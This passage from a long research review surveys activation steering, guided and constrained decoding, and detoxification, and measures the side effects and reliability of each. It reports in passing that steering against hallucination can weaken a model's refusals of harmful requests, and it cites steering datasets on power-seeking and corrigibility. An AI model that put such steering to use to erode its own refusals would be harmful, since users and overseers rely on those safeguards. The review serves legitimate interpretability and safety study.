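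The linear view also predicts some side effects better than others. An earlier theory, which assumed that concepts have perpendicular directions, predicted that steering leaves the probabilities of other concepts unchanged. Taimeskhanov and colleagues think this prediction may hold for concepts nearly perpendicular to the steering vector, but not for those entangled with the target concept.

### Steering that follows the hidden state

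If the right direction changes from place to place, the obvious solution is to change the added vector to match. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) provides the clearest case for doing so. Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 8B questions such as which day comes four days after Monday, and averaged the hidden states for each correct answer. The seven averages lay around a loop in the order of the week.

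A straight line between two days cuts across the inside of the loop, where the model's states don't normally lie. If the loop were a perfect circle, the midpoint between Monday and Thursday would be more than three-quarters of the way to the centre. When Wurgaft and colleagues moved the hidden state along straight lines, probability jumped between days that aren't neighbours, whereas moving it along the loop shifted probability from Monday to Tuesday to Wednesday to Thursday. Across four tasks, covering days, months, letters and ages, the curved paths kept the model's output on average 2.8 times closer to its natural range than straight lines did. However, all four tasks involve concepts with a known order and a short correct answer, and it isn't obvious what the curve for politeness would look like.

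Raval and colleagues looked for curvature in less tidy concepts, such as power-seeking. They trained networks to estimate the surface on which the hidden states lie, then divided the distance between pairs of states along the surface by the straight-line distance. This ratio would be 1 on a flat surface, but it was often well above 1. However, their method lengthens distances wherever the trained networks disagree, so some of the apparent curvature may come from uncertainty about where the surface is.

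Their steering method, Curveball, first maps the hidden state into a space that includes products of its entries. A straight step in that space corresponds to a curved one among the original states. On multiple-choice questions about four behaviours in two small models, Curveball beat linear steering in seven of eight cases. In the Llama model, it raised the probability of the power-seeking answer by 47 percentage points, compared with 16 for linear steering. But when the same model wrote freely, linear steering did better on three of four traits. It raised the rudeness score by 86 points out of 100, compared with 26 for Curveball.

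Li and colleagues first ran a simpler test of whether context matters. They found the 64 states most similar to the current hidden state among examples of the wanted behaviour, then pushed the current state towards their average. For two of the three behaviours they tried, this raised accuracy on multiple-choice questions more than an equally large push along a fixed vector. Neither method worked for the third, narcissism. This is fairly direct evidence for the second premise, since the two methods differ mainly in whether the direction depends on the current state.

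The full method trains a small network to score how strongly a hidden state expresses the concept. It then moves each hidden state along the score's gradient, the direction that raises the score fastest, and recalculates that direction as the model generates its answer. On multiple-choice questions with Llama-2-7B, it reached 87% accuracy, compared with 62% for a fixed vector and 74% for the best competing method. In free writing its lead was small, at 2.86 on a five-point scale against 2.82 for a competitor that also trains its vector. The method also steers several layers in coordination, so not all of its improvement over a fixed vector at one layer comes from adapting to context.

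Other methods change less. *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models* (2026) keeps the direction fixed and calculates only the strength from the current state, as

a = c · h + b

where training sets the vector c and the constant b. Jin, Deng and colleagues, in *Beyond Steering Vector*, replace the usual single push, which is the same at every position in the text, with a flow-based method. Nguyen and colleagues keep the length of the hidden state constant and rotate it until it has a chosen cosine with the target direction. Many states meet that condition, and their method searches for the one with the least estimated collateral damage. Compared with rotating straight towards the target, this changed average accuracy by between −0.25 and +0.33 percentage points in four models, so taking account of the overlaps brought very little.

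Most of these methods adapt more closely to the hidden state but don't make it easier to interpret. With the gradient method of Li and colleagues, a user can't tell the direction of the push until the model has processed the prefix, and another trained network then determines it. The loop of weekdays is more promising because a person can name the day at each point on it, and so knows what a step along the loop should do before taking it.

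## Changing the odds of the next token

Guided decoding acts directly on the probabilities of particular tokens, so it avoids the non-linear layers that make steering hard to predict. If opacity were the only reason interventions have unexpected effects, guided decoding should have few of them.

### Temperature and bans

The simplest methods, changing the temperature and banning tokens, require only arithmetic. If one token is 3 times as likely as another, a temperature of 0.5 makes it 9 times as likely.

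Banning a token sets its probability to zero and redistributes that probability among the other tokens in proportion to their own. After "So long and thanks for", banning "all" raises "the" from 0.33 to 0.59, "your" from 0.15 to 0.26 and "that" from 0.08 to 0.15. But banning one token may not rule out a word, because the model can often spell the word from smaller tokens.

### Reweighting with a classifier

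To control a quality like formality, Yang and Klein (2021), in *FUDGE*, use a classifier, a network that estimates the probability that a text has some attribute. They multiply it by the model's own probability:

P(token | prefix, attribute) ∝ P(token | prefix) · P(attribute | prefix + token)

Suppose that after "Do you" the model gives "want" a probability of 0.8 and "prefer" 0.2. The classifier estimates that the finished text will be formal with probability 0.1 after "want" and 0.8 after "prefer". Multiplying the two probabilities for each word gives 0.08 and 0.16. Rescaled to sum to 1, these give "prefer" a probability of two-thirds.

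The classifier estimates from a prefix whether the whole text will have the attribute. Yang and Klein train it on fragments of complete texts, each given the label of the text it came from. In one test, GPT-2 Medium had to complete the closing couplets of Shakespeare's 154 sonnets with a line that rhymed, kept the metre and ended a sentence. It succeeded 44% of the time with FUDGE, 21% after fine-tuning, and never without either. One successful line ended "That's pretty clear", where "pretty" filled the syllables needed to put "clear" in the rhyming position.

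Running a classifier on every candidate token is slow when the vocabulary has tens of thousands of them. *GeDi* (Krause, Gotmare and colleagues, 2020) instead uses a small language model trained to write wanted or unwanted text, depending on a label. It compares how likely each candidate is under the two labels, then uses Bayes' rule to calculate the probability that the text belongs to the wanted class. Words equally common under both labels cancel out, so a model trained on positive and negative film reviews doesn't fill other texts with film vocabulary. GPT2-XL took 0.095 seconds per token with this guidance and 0.060 without it.

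GeDi also raises the class probability to a power ω, which sets the strength of the control. In the formality example, ω = 2 would increase the probability of "prefer" to 94%.

### Combining several models' logits

Liu, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *DExperts*, fine-tune one small model on wanted text (the expert) and another on unwanted text (the anti-expert). They then add the difference between their logits to those of the main model:

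z + α(z⁺ − z⁻)

Here z, z⁺ and z⁻ are the logits of the main model, the expert and the anti-expert, and α is the strength. The formula multiplies each token's probability by (P⁺/P⁻)^α before rescaling. If the expert gives a token half the probability that the anti-expert does, α = 2 multiplies the token's probability by a quarter.

In a test on GPT-2 Large with 10,000 harmless prompts and 25 continuations of each, an automatic classifier found at least one toxic continuation for 52% of prompts without control, 22% with GeDi and 13% with DExperts. Both methods also made the text less natural. Its perplexity under a larger model (e raised to the average negative log-probability per token) rose from 25 to 32 with DExperts and to 60 with GeDi.

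With all of these methods, a user can see the new probabilities but not why the classifier gave "prefer" 0.8 or why the anti-expert favoured a particular word, because these guides are neural networks too.

### PPLM, which changes hidden states

*Plug and Play Language Models* (Dathathri, Madotto and colleagues, 2019) also uses a classifier, but its method, PPLM, acts inside the model. It changes the keys and values, which are vectors the attention mechanism has stored for earlier positions in the text.

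To steer towards science, for example, PPLM adds up the next-token probabilities of a list of scientific words. It calculates the gradient of the logarithm of this sum to find the direction of change in the keys and values that would raise the sum fastest. PPLM changes them in that direction in small steps, usually 3 to 10, while a penalty keeps the new probabilities close to the original ones. It then recomputes the next-token probabilities, blends them with the originals and draws a token.

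Human raters judged 47% of the resulting texts to be on topic, compared with 11% from unaltered GPT-2. In a separate comparison, PPLM with selection among several samples scored 48%, while directly raising the probabilities of the listed words scored 36%. Dathathri and colleagues note that PPLM also made related words that were not on the list more likely, such as "philosophers" in a text about science. This effect is useful, but nobody could predict it from the list alone, because it depends on how the model's layers respond to the altered vectors. Hewitt and colleagues later compared PPLM with control through the readable word vectors of their Backpack model.

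PPLM is also slow. Krause and colleagues measured 3.1 seconds per token on GPT2-XL, more than 30 times as long as GeDi.

### From one token to a whole text

Suppose half of all texts begin with the word A and half with the word B. A banned word comes next in 90% of the texts that begin with A and in none of those that begin with B.

One way to enforce the ban is to generate complete texts and throw away the ones that break it. Out of 1,000 texts, this would leave 50 that begin with A and 500 that begin with B, so A would start 9% of the remaining texts. Another way is to mask the banned word, setting its probability to zero at each step. Since neither A nor B is banned, the mask changes nothing at the first step, and A still starts 50% of texts. The model then has to continue those texts in a way it would otherwise have chosen only one time in ten.

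*Attention Meets Reachability* (2026) gives the next-token probabilities that would reproduce the first result:

P(token | prefix, rule) = P(token | prefix) · h(prefix + token) / h(prefix)

Here h is the probability that the unaltered model, continuing from that point, will finish the text without breaking the rule. It is 0.1 after A, 1 after B and 0.55 before either, so the probability of A becomes 0.5 × 0.1 / 0.55, or about 0.09. Masking checks only whether a legal ending is still possible, not how likely one is.

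*The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs* (2026) measures how much a mask distorts a single step as

log(1/α)

where α is the probability that the model gave to all the allowed tokens together. In the example, this is 0 at the first step and 2.3 after A. A user watching the probabilities would see nothing unusual at the first step, even though that is where the two methods diverge. These effects also multiply over a text, as *AdapTrack* (2025) derives. If a mask removes half the probability at each of ten steps, the finished text becomes 1,024 times as likely relative to one in which the mask removed nothing.

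*Sequential Monte Carlo Steering of Large Language Models using Probabilistic Programs* (Lew, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the problem with the prompt "The Fed says" and a ban on words of more than five letters. Masking allowed the tokens "mortg" and "infl" because neither had broken the rule yet. Once the model had generated either one, it could do little except leave "mortgage" or "inflation" unfinished.

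### What detoxification removed

Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021), in *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, used PPLM, GeDi, fine-tuning and output filtering to make GPT-2 Medium less toxic, meaning less likely to produce insults, threats and similar language. To study the side effects, they measured perplexity on harmless tweets, where a higher value means that the model finds the text less likely. PPLM multiplied perplexity by 2.1 for tweets in White-Aligned English and by 4.3 for tweets that mentioned minority identities with words such as "gay" or "Muslim".

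Stronger control widened the perplexity gap between dialects. Without GeDi, perplexity was about three times as high on African-American English as on equivalent tweets in White-Aligned English. At the highest control strength Xu and colleagues tried, it was almost 400 times as high. Crowdworkers also compared continuations of 50 tweets in each dialect and rated the detoxified models' output worse after prompts in African-American English.

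Xu and colleagues trace this to the training labels. Annotators often misjudge African-American English as toxic, and many toxic comments target minorities, so classifiers learn to associate the dialect and the identity words with toxicity. Part of the general rise in perplexity probably occurs because the guides were trained on online comments, while the tests used tweets.

Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, found a similar pattern in a 1.4-billion-parameter model. Removing toxic documents from the training data raised the model's loss (the average negative log-probability per token) more on text about female actors than on text about male actors, and more on African-American English than on White-Aligned English. These results come from filtering training data rather than guiding decoding, but the filter used the same sort of toxicity classifier.

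They also tested a filter that draws up to four samples and stops when a classifier rates one as very unlikely to be toxic. This raised the loss by only 0.09 to 0.13 across all groups, which looks reassuring. But Welbl and colleagues prove that even an extremely biased filter can leave the loss almost unchanged. If a filter accepts every text with a probability of at least ε, it can't raise the loss on a text of n tokens by more than

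−ln(ε) / n

A filter could reject 99% of texts about women and accept all others. For a text of 100 tokens, the average loss per token would rise by at most 0.046, although texts about women could become up to 100 times rarer relative to the rest. A small change in average loss can therefore accompany a large change in which texts the model writes.

These models are small and old, so the sizes of the effects are weak evidence about current models. But the mechanism doesn't depend on model size, because a guide with biased labels will push any model in the same direction.

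### Forced formats and reasoning

Grammar-constrained decoding masks every token that would break a formal set of rules, called a grammar. Its main use is to make models produce JSON, a format with labelled fields that other programs can read. Unlike a toxicity classifier, a grammar is completely readable, so anyone can check whether it allows a token. It also guarantees that a finished answer has the right form.

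In *The Format Tax*, Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026) tested whether forced formats make models reason worse. They gave ten models mathematics, science, logic and writing tasks, and compared free answers with answers in JSON, XML, Markdown and LaTeX. They ran the same prompts with and without the mask to separate its effect from that of the instructions. For six models with downloadable weights, asking for a format lowered accuracy by an average of 3.9 percentage points, and enforcing it with a mask lowered accuracy by another 1.6. Masking raised the share of correctly formatted answers from 56% to 92%.

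Masking therefore distorts probabilities in theory, but in these tests it did less harm than the instruction to use the format, which is an ordinary sentence that anyone can understand. Lee and colleagues limit the finding to formats that concern only presentation, so it may not hold for grammars that enforce correct code.

Three of the four commercial models lost little or no accuracy when asked for a format, but one of those three, GPT-5.4-nano, lost much of its accuracy under some masks. On competition mathematics, asking it for XML lowered its accuracy by about 3 points, whereas enforcing XML lowered it by 59. The masked model wrote placeholders such as "Proceed to solve by algebraic constraints" where the answer belonged. No one could have predicted this from the grammar alone, because its predecessor, GPT-5-nano, scored 87% with the same prompt and grammar, compared with 29.5% for the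 newer model. Lee and colleagues suspect that the newer model's training in structured output covered mainly JSON.

Fan (2026) argues in *Capacity, Not Format* that formats do harm when a problem is close to the limit of what a model can do. Fan mostly asked for formats in the prompt rather than enforcing them with masks. On 100 hard mathematics problems, a detailed JSON template left Claude Sonnet 4.6 at about 89% but cut Claude Haiku 4.5 from 89% to 53%. Haiku scored 81% when asked for the same information in ordinary prose. On 133 problems from the AIME, a mathematics competition, Opus 4.7 fell from 96% to 91%, a difference of only seven problems.

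The two studies disagree about Haiku, which lost nothing in Lee and colleagues' tests but not in Fan's. Fan's template was long, and much of Haiku's loss came from answers cut off at the length limit, which may explain the difference. The limit can't fully explain the losses in other models, since GPT-4o-mini lost 28 points even with four times the limit. Fan also cites Yuan and colleagues (2026), who found no causal effect of format in 43 of 48 scenarios.

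Both studies found that letting a model reason freely and format its answer afterwards recovers most of the loss. Lee and colleagues tried this in 72 combinations of model, task and format, and it significantly improved accuracy in 42 and worsened it in 2. *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs* suggests that drafting first helps with masks because, with the draft in the prefix, the model gives more probability to tokens that the grammar allows, so the mask has less to remove.

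### Sampling from the whole-text distribution

One direct response to the A/B example is to aim for the 9% instead of the 50%. Rejection sampling does this exactly, by throwing away texts that break the rule. On average it needs 1/Z attempts per accepted text, where Z is the share of unaltered texts that obey the rule. That is 1.8 attempts in the example, but a million if only one text in a million passes.

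Grammar-aligned decoding tries to reach the same distribution by estimating h for each candidate token. According to *Correctness-Guaranteed Code Generation via Constrained Decoding* (2025), Park and colleagues (2024) estimate it from a bank of earlier samples, which works only if the bank covers the valid outputs well. *Future Validity is the Missing Statistic* (2026) describes an estimate that needs less computation: it adds up the probabilities of the allowed tokens one step ahead. That would solve the A/B example but miss a banned word that becomes likely two steps later.

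Sequential Monte Carlo avoids estimating h in advance. The program generates several texts, called particles, in parallel and applies the mask to each. Whenever the mask removes some of a particle's next-token probability, the program multiplies the particle's weight by the share that is left. With 100 particles, about 50 would start with A and 50 with B. After the next step, each A particle would have a weight of 0.1 and each B particle a weight of 1. The A particles would then hold 5/55 of the total weight, which is the correct 9%. From time to time, the program copies particles with high weights and drops those with low ones, so it spends less time on unpromising texts.

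The results are guaranteed to approach the correct distribution as the number of particles grows. *Grammar Control for Language Learning with Sequential Monte Carlo* (2026) notes that they are biased when the number is limited. With two particles, both start with A a quarter of the time, and the weights can't correct that. If the program picks one of the two by weight, about 30% of texts start with A.

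In *Syntactic and Semantic Control of Large Language Models via Sequential Monte Carlo*, Loula, LeBrun and colleagues (2025) tested the method on data-science code, database queries, planning goals and molecules. Small models using it outperformed models more than eight times their size. The methods whose outputs came closest to the whole-text distribution also did best on the tasks, so the theoretical correction helped in practice. The user has to run the model on several texts at once, and Lew and colleagues compare the computation this takes to that of beam search, a common method that also keeps several candidate texts.

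*Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* (2025) presents a method that starts with one valid text. It repeatedly cuts the text at a random point, writes a new ending under the mask, and uses a probabilistic rule to decide whether to keep the result. Every version obeys the grammar. More rounds bring the samples closer to the whole-text distribution but require more generation.

Other corrections save time during generation by doing extra training beforehand. *GrammarRL* (2026) uses reinforcement learning to adapt the model to working under a mask, and *Sampling for Quality* (2026) mentions methods that train extra networks to estimate how a partial text will turn out. Both replace a calculation with learned weights that are hard to interpret.

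### Opaque guides and unknown endings

The detoxification studies provide evidence that an opaque guide can cause side effects. Xu and colleagues found that output filtering also did worse on African-American English, even though it chooses among finished texts and so doesn't have to look ahead. If developers could have read the classifier's rules, they might have noticed the weight it gave to the word "gay" before they used the classifier. Sampling correctly from the whole-text distribution wouldn't have helped, because it would have applied the classifier's bias more faithfully.

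A grammar mask's rule is readable, but its effect on the text depends on everything the model might write next. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^94 possible continuations of 20 tokens. Even if people could read every part of the language model, they would still have to add up the probabilities of the continuations that obey the rule to predict the effect. In a much simpler model, where each token depended only on the one before, a program could calculate this sum by working backwards from the end.

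People can also estimate h without understanding the model. They could generate 100 continuations after A and count those that avoid the banned word, which would typically give an estimate within about 3 percentage points of the true 10%. This takes little compute for one decision, but a great deal if it is repeated for every candidate at every step.

An exact calculation would still leave the user to decide what they want. Suppose A is the name of a group that people often insult online, and the banned word is an insult. Even with a perfect list of insults, sampling from the whole-text distribution would cut the share of texts that begin with the group's name from 50% to 9%. Masking would keep the share at 50%, but the model would then continue those texts in ways it otherwise rarely would. Someone who wants to remove the insults without reducing mentions of the group may prefer masking,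 even though its results are further from the whole-text distribution.

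## How often steering fails, and what else it changes

Steering can work on average and still do the opposite of what the user wanted on some inputs. If a steering vector makes a concise answer more likely on six questions out of ten and less likely on the other four, its average effect may look good, but a user can't tell what it will do on a new question. The third premise of the opacity argument is that results in tested contexts don't settle what happens in untested ones. Measurements of how often steering fails and what else it changes show how much this matters in practice.

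### Inputs that move the wrong way

Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, tested steering on 40 sets of multiple-choice questions, using Llama-2-7B-Chat and Qwen-1.5-14B-Chat. Each set concerns one behaviour. In the set on impatience, for example, a question may offer the model 10 dollars now or 100 dollars after a week. For every question they computed

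logit of the answer that shows the behaviour − logit of the other answer

at seven steering strengths from −1.5 to 1.5, and fitted a straight line through the results. A positive slope means that steering works as intended. A negative slope means that a vector for impatience makes the model more inclined to wait for the 100 dollars.

For several behaviours, almost half of the questions had a negative slope. These questions were of the same kind as those used to compute the vector, so a change of context can't explain the failures.

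The letter in front of the answer explains part of the variation between questions. The model was easier to steer towards corrigibility when the corrigible answer was B, but towards self-awareness when the self-aware answer was A. Tan and colleagues had assigned the letters at random, which should keep a general preference for A or B out of the vector but doesn't stop the vector from working better for one letter than the other. In some sets, the letter and whether the answer was "Yes" or "No" together explained much of the variation, while in others most of it remained unexplained.

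Next, Tan and colleagues added instructions to the prompts that encouraged or discouraged the behaviour. Vectors that had worked well on the original prompts usually worked on the altered ones too, though on average less well, especially in Qwen. They carried over better when the unsteered model behaved similarly on both sets of prompts. This is a problem because people mostly want steering for behaviour the model doesn't already show.

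*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* uses 36 of these question sets and the same Llama model. Steering lowered the probability of the wanted answer on about a third of the questions, ranging from 3% to 50% depending on the behaviour. These figures include reductions too small to change the model's answer, so they overstate how often a user would notice a failure.

The thesis found two properties of the training examples that predict which behaviours will be hard to steer. The first is how closely the differences between paired examples agree in direction, because differences that point in different directions partly cancel out when averaged into the steering vector. A typical difference was about twice as long as the steering vector for the behaviours that were easiest to steer, and more than four times as long for the hardest. The second is how well the hidden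 states of examples with the behaviour separate from those without it along the steering direction. They form two distinct groups for easily steered behaviours but overlap for the others.

These properties predict which behaviours are risky to steer, but not on which questions steering will fail. The thesis also compared vectors from seven kinds of training example, some of which added an instruction or five sample answers. For the same behaviour, the cosine similarity between these vectors ranged from 0.07 to 0.86. Mostly the same behaviours were easy to steer whichever kind of vector was used, and no kind was clearly the best. Results on individual questions varied much more between vectors, and in some pairs one vector tended to succeed where the other failed.

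These results support the third premise more strongly for single inputs than for whole behaviours. If steering towards impatience fails on 45% of tested questions, it will probably fail on about 45% of similar new ones. That failure rate is a clear reason for caution when deciding whether to use the vector at all, but it is little help to someone who needs the right answer to a particular question.

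### Broad aims and exact wording

Success also depends on how exactly the user specifies the target. Xu and colleagues tested related aims at three levels of detail. A broad aim might be to express autonomy, a narrower one to express it by presenting decisions as one's own, and the narrowest to use the word "self-authored". A judging model scored each answer from 0 to 4 for the target concept, for following the instruction and for fluency. The harmonic means of these scores for personality targets on Gemma-2-9B were:

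| Method | Broad aim | Given manner | Exact wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| No control | 0.58 | 1.01 | 0.06 |
| Prompt | 2.99 | 3.21 | 3.17 |
| Difference of means | 3.10 | 3.10 | 0.05 |
| RePS, a trained steering vector | 3.04 | 3.48 | 2.12 |

The difference-of-means vector worked about as well as the prompt for other targets, but when the target was a particular word, it worked no better than not steering the model. RePS did better in that case on Gemma, but on Qwen and Llama models it scored below 0.9 for exact wording, while prompts scored at least 3.3.

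Stronger steering didn't solve the problem. In the cases Xu and colleagues examined, the concept score often stayed low even after the answers had deteriorated in other ways. A likely reason is that the vector shifts the model's output in the same way at every token, whereas a phrase like "self-authored" has to appear once, in a place where it makes sense. Steering may be a reasonable way to set a tone, but it is a poor way to produce a required word, and it fails at this regularly enough that users can plan around it.

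### Twenty-three methods compared

In October 2026, Yang and colleagues made the broadest comparison of target effects with side effects. They tested 23 methods on Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. Nineteen steer activations, and the other four are LoRA, full fine-tuning and two kinds of prompt. For one kind, called Prompt Steering, another language model writes a short prompt for each target. The other is a fixed sentence with the target's name filled in.

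The targets were 500 concepts, mostly topics rather than character traits. Of the 15 measures, one covers the target effect and eleven cover side effects:

- relevance to the question and fluency
- knowledge (the exam questions of the MMLU benchmark), language understanding, mathematics and following precise instructions
- truthfulness and two kinds of social bias
- compliance with harmful requests and refusal of harmless ones

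The remaining three concern how well the effect carries over to other languages, how many training examples a method needs, and how much its results depend on which examples it gets.

Yang and colleagues combine the eleven side effects by dividing each loss by the range of its scale and averaging the results. A drop of 0.4 in relevance, which is scored from 0 to 2, counts as 0.2. They plot this average against the target effect at each steering strength, which gives a curve for every adjustable method. To beat a prompt outright, a method's curve would need a point with both a stronger target effect and smaller side effects than the prompt.

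No activation method had such a point on either model. A-PSR, which learns its intervention from generated prompts and adapts its strength to each token, came closest to combining strong effects with moderate side effects. On the larger model, it raised the concept score by 1.30 points out of 2 and worsened the side-effect scores by an average of 12% of each scale. Trained interventions generally did better than directions computed from hidden states without further training.

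The average counts a loss of fluency the same as an equal loss in mathematics, though few users would. Yang and colleagues therefore drew a million random sets of weights. Prompt Steering remained unbeaten under more than 99.8% of them on both models. When they drew weights concentrated on a few measures, this share fell to 89% on the smaller model and 92% on the larger one. Someone who cares mainly about one ability may therefore find that another method suits them better.

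The absolute size of the side effects is harder to interpret. The instructions for writing the training examples called for answers related to the concept, even if they were not fully coherent overall. An answer about tax returns that keeps mentioning volcanoes will lose points for relevance, but the method was trained to produce roughly that kind of answer. The comparison with prompting is still fair, because the prompts also called for the concept whether or not it fitted the question.

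For three methods on the smaller model, Yang and colleagues' tests in English and other languages gave these results, as changes on two-point scales:

| Method | Concept gain, English | Concept gain, other languages | Relevance loss, English | Relevance loss, other languages | Fluency loss, English | Fluency loss, other languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Steering | 0.96 | 1.03 | 0.11 | 0.20 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
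| A-PSR | 1.31 | 1.34 | 0.48 | 0.58 | 0.07 | 0.05 |
| Difference of means | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.61 | 0.26 | 0.58 |

With the difference-of-means vector, the losses in relevance and fluency more than doubled outside English, while the concept gain stayed the same. The drop in performance was smaller on the larger model, where the vector kept 88% of its overall improvement in the other languages, compared with 46% on the smaller model. On the larger model, A-PSR did about as well as Prompt Steering.

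Side effects can also be helpful. When Yang and colleagues steered weakly, some methods improved other measures. To find out why, they reversed the direction of the vectors on the smaller model and measured MMLU accuracy again. Some of the gains disappeared or turned into losses. If any slight disturbance helped the model, the direction wouldn't have mattered, so these vectors probably affect something that the MMLU questions also depend on. Still, it is hard to see how anyone could have predicted which topics would improve a model's MMLU accuracy.

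### Hallucination, bias and politics

Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025), in *SteeringSafety*, concentrate on behaviour that matters for safety. They applied five steering methods to Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B. Their aims included reducing social bias and hallucination, which is when a model states things that are false or contradict its source. They then compared the steered and unsteered models on 18 datasets. Their summary measure of side effects, which they call entanglement, is

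√(average of the squared changes on the other datasets)

Squaring the changes gives large ones more weight and ignores their direction. If one of four scores changes by 20 points and the others stay the same, the result is 10, compared with 5 for a simple average.

Reasoning hardly changed, with entanglement below 2% whatever they steered. Moral and political judgements changed the most, along with social behaviour such as flattering the user or prolonging the conversation. A developer who checked a steered model only on reasoning tests would have missed most of the side effects.

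The political changes were the strangest, because steering against hallucination has no obvious connection to politics. Steering against answers that contradict a supplied text made Gemma agree more often with left-leaning statements and Llama with right-leaning ones. Across the models, the shifts from hallucination steering ranged from 28% to the left to 25% to the right. Siu and colleagues also found that steering against hallucination can weaken a model's refusals of harmful requests.

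The largest swings occurred when Siu and colleagues left out a safeguard they normally used, which rejects any combination of layer and strength that changes next-token probabilities on ordinary instructions too much. Leaving it out often made steering more effective but more than doubled entanglement. Another safeguard applies the vector only when the prompt's hidden states resemble a set of reference states. It reduced the side effects of steering against hallucination but worked poorly for bias, because the bias questions were too similar to ordinary instructions and the vector was applied when it shouldn't have been.

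Two methods reduced unsupported claims in Llama by similar amounts, but one also reduced answers that contradicted a supplied text, while the other increased them. Vectors with the same target effect can therefore have different side effects. This weakens the argument, made in reply to the first premise, that nobody needs to know which of several vectors a model really uses as long as they all produce the wanted behaviour. However, the two methods apply their vectors at different tokens, so the vectors alone may not explain the difference.

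Siu and colleagues hypothesize that overlapping concepts cause entanglement, but they didn't test this. Their results can't show whether a model with separate, readable concepts would have avoided the political shifts.

### Character traits that move together

Chen, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Vectors*, made steering vectors for character traits such as sycophancy, the tendency to flatter users and agree with them. They found that steering strongly against a trait can also lower accuracy on MMLU, so making a model less sycophantic this way may also reduce its knowledge, or at least its ability to use that knowledge in answers.

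*What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) used persona vectors to compare two open models. Both already showed traits desirable in a clinician, such as empathy, and steering could make both show undesirable ones, such as premature reassurance. Steering could also make both more sarcastic or impolite, but several personality vectors that easily changed one model had little effect on the other. The best layer for steering also differed, so a developer can't assume that a vector recipe that works on one model will work on another.

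Many studies of personality use the Big Five traits of openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. If each trait's direction were perpendicular to the others, a user could adjust one trait without changing the rest. *Activation Steering with Jungian Cognitive Functions* (2026) reports that Bhandari and colleagues (2026) found that the directions depend on one another. *Activation-Space Personality Steering* (2025) also reports this kind of overlap, for example between agreeableness and openness. Forcing the directions to be perpendicular removed the overlap but also made steering much less effective, so the overlapping part evidently contributed to the effect.

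The overlap can be so large that the intended traits are barely distinct. *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors* (2026) describes a search for five independent directions in a model's behavior as an agent, which mostly found one, governing whether the model asks the user or acts by itself. The experimenters could also read a trait equally well from two directions, but only one worked for steering, so being able to read a trait from a model's hidden states doesn't guarantee being able to control it.

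Other results are more encouraging. *Controllable and explainable personality sliders for LLMs at inference time* (2026) trains the vectors one after another, so that each accounts for the changes made by earlier ones. This made the vectors nearly perpendicular and allowed control of all five traits at once. *PERSONA* (2026) also reports independent control of several traits, although its vectors for "nervous" and "careless" are similar, probably because texts often describe anxious people as inattentive.

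A person would easily predict the overlap between nervousness and carelessness, but the political effects of steering against hallucination are harder to predict. Human associations between traits may be a useful first guess about side effects, even without looking inside the model.

### What a style instruction changes

Prompts have side effects as well. Cho and colleagues asked GPT-5-mini, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3-8B to answer in 12 styles, such as "concise", "friendly" or "expert". A judging model compared each styled answer with an answer to the same message without a style instruction, and picked the one that showed a given quality more strongly. If it picked the styled answer 50% of the time, the instruction made no difference to that quality on average.

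Answers from models told to be concise seemed more expert than the neutral ones only 26% of the time, and more helpful only 23% of the time. Asking for expertise reduced concision much less, with those answers seeming more concise than the neutral ones 43% of the time. Oddly, asking for empathy made answers seem slightly more impartial, but asking for impartiality made them seem less empathetic.

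Cho and colleagues then tried to restore the lost expertise in Llama-3, either by asking for both qualities or by keeping the request for concision and adding a steering vector for expertise:

| Method | More concise than neutral | More expert than neutral |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt for "concise" | 81% | 28% |
| Prompt for "expert" | 48% | 71% |
| Prompt for "concise and expert" | 48% | 71% |
| Prompt for "concise", plus expertise vector | 37% | 66% |

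Asking for both expertise and conciseness gave practically the same result as asking for expertise alone. The steering vector did slightly worse on both. Other combinations worked well. In Qwen3, asking for politeness made answers seem less efficient, but asking for both politeness and efficiency improved efficiency and raised the result for politeness from 70% to 98%.

The effects of a prompt also depend on context. Telling Llama-3 to be impartial generally strengthened the other qualities in task-oriented conversations but weakened most of them in everyday ones. A developer who tested the instruction only on customer enquiries would misjudge its effect on small talk.

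These figures measure how expert an answer seems, not whether it is correct. Longer answers also tended to score higher on qualities such as friendliness and empathy. If the judge treats length as a sign of expertise, it will rate a short answer lower even when an expert would have written the same thing.

### Small models and automatic judges

Nearly all of these results come from open models with 2 to 14 billion parameters, many of them released in 2024 or earlier. Siu and colleagues found that the ranking of steering methods was stable across three Qwen models, but the largest had only 7 billion parameters. The difference-of-means vector lost much less in other languages on the larger Gemma model than on the smaller one, which suggests that some side effects may shrink with size. GPT-5-mini, the only commercial model that Cho and colleagues tested, also showed weak side effects in task-oriented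 conversations. The exact percentages may well not hold for the far larger models that most people use today.

Many of the scores come from language models acting as judges. Yang and colleagues cite an earlier check of the same judging prompts, in which five people each rated 30 steered texts. The judge's scores correlated with the human ratings about as well (0.58) as the human ratings correlated with one another (0.57), but the people didn't agree especially well. Xu and colleagues warn that judges may give too much or too little credit for exact wording. Multiple-choice and mathematics questions avoid this problem because they have correct answers.

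The texts were also short. Yang and colleagues gave their judge at most 128 tokens, and Cho and colleagues recorded only the first reply in each conversation. Since the effects of steering can build up over an answer, side effects in long conversations may be larger than in these tests, or different.

### Why prompting can work without readable parts

In Yang and colleagues' tests, prompting had a better trade-off than steering. This suggests that opacity is not the main cause of side effects, because a prompt acts through the same non-linear layers as a steering vector, and the person writing it knows just as little about the hidden states it produces.

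Training is the most plausible explanation. Developers train chat models on many instructions and reward them for following the instruction while still answering the question, but don't train them to respond sensibly to an added vector. Yang and colleagues suggest that prompts benefit from this training, and that steering methods with trained interventions do better because the interventions also learn from the text they produce. On this view, people can make an opaque intervention more reliable by training it for the result they want, without understanding its parts.

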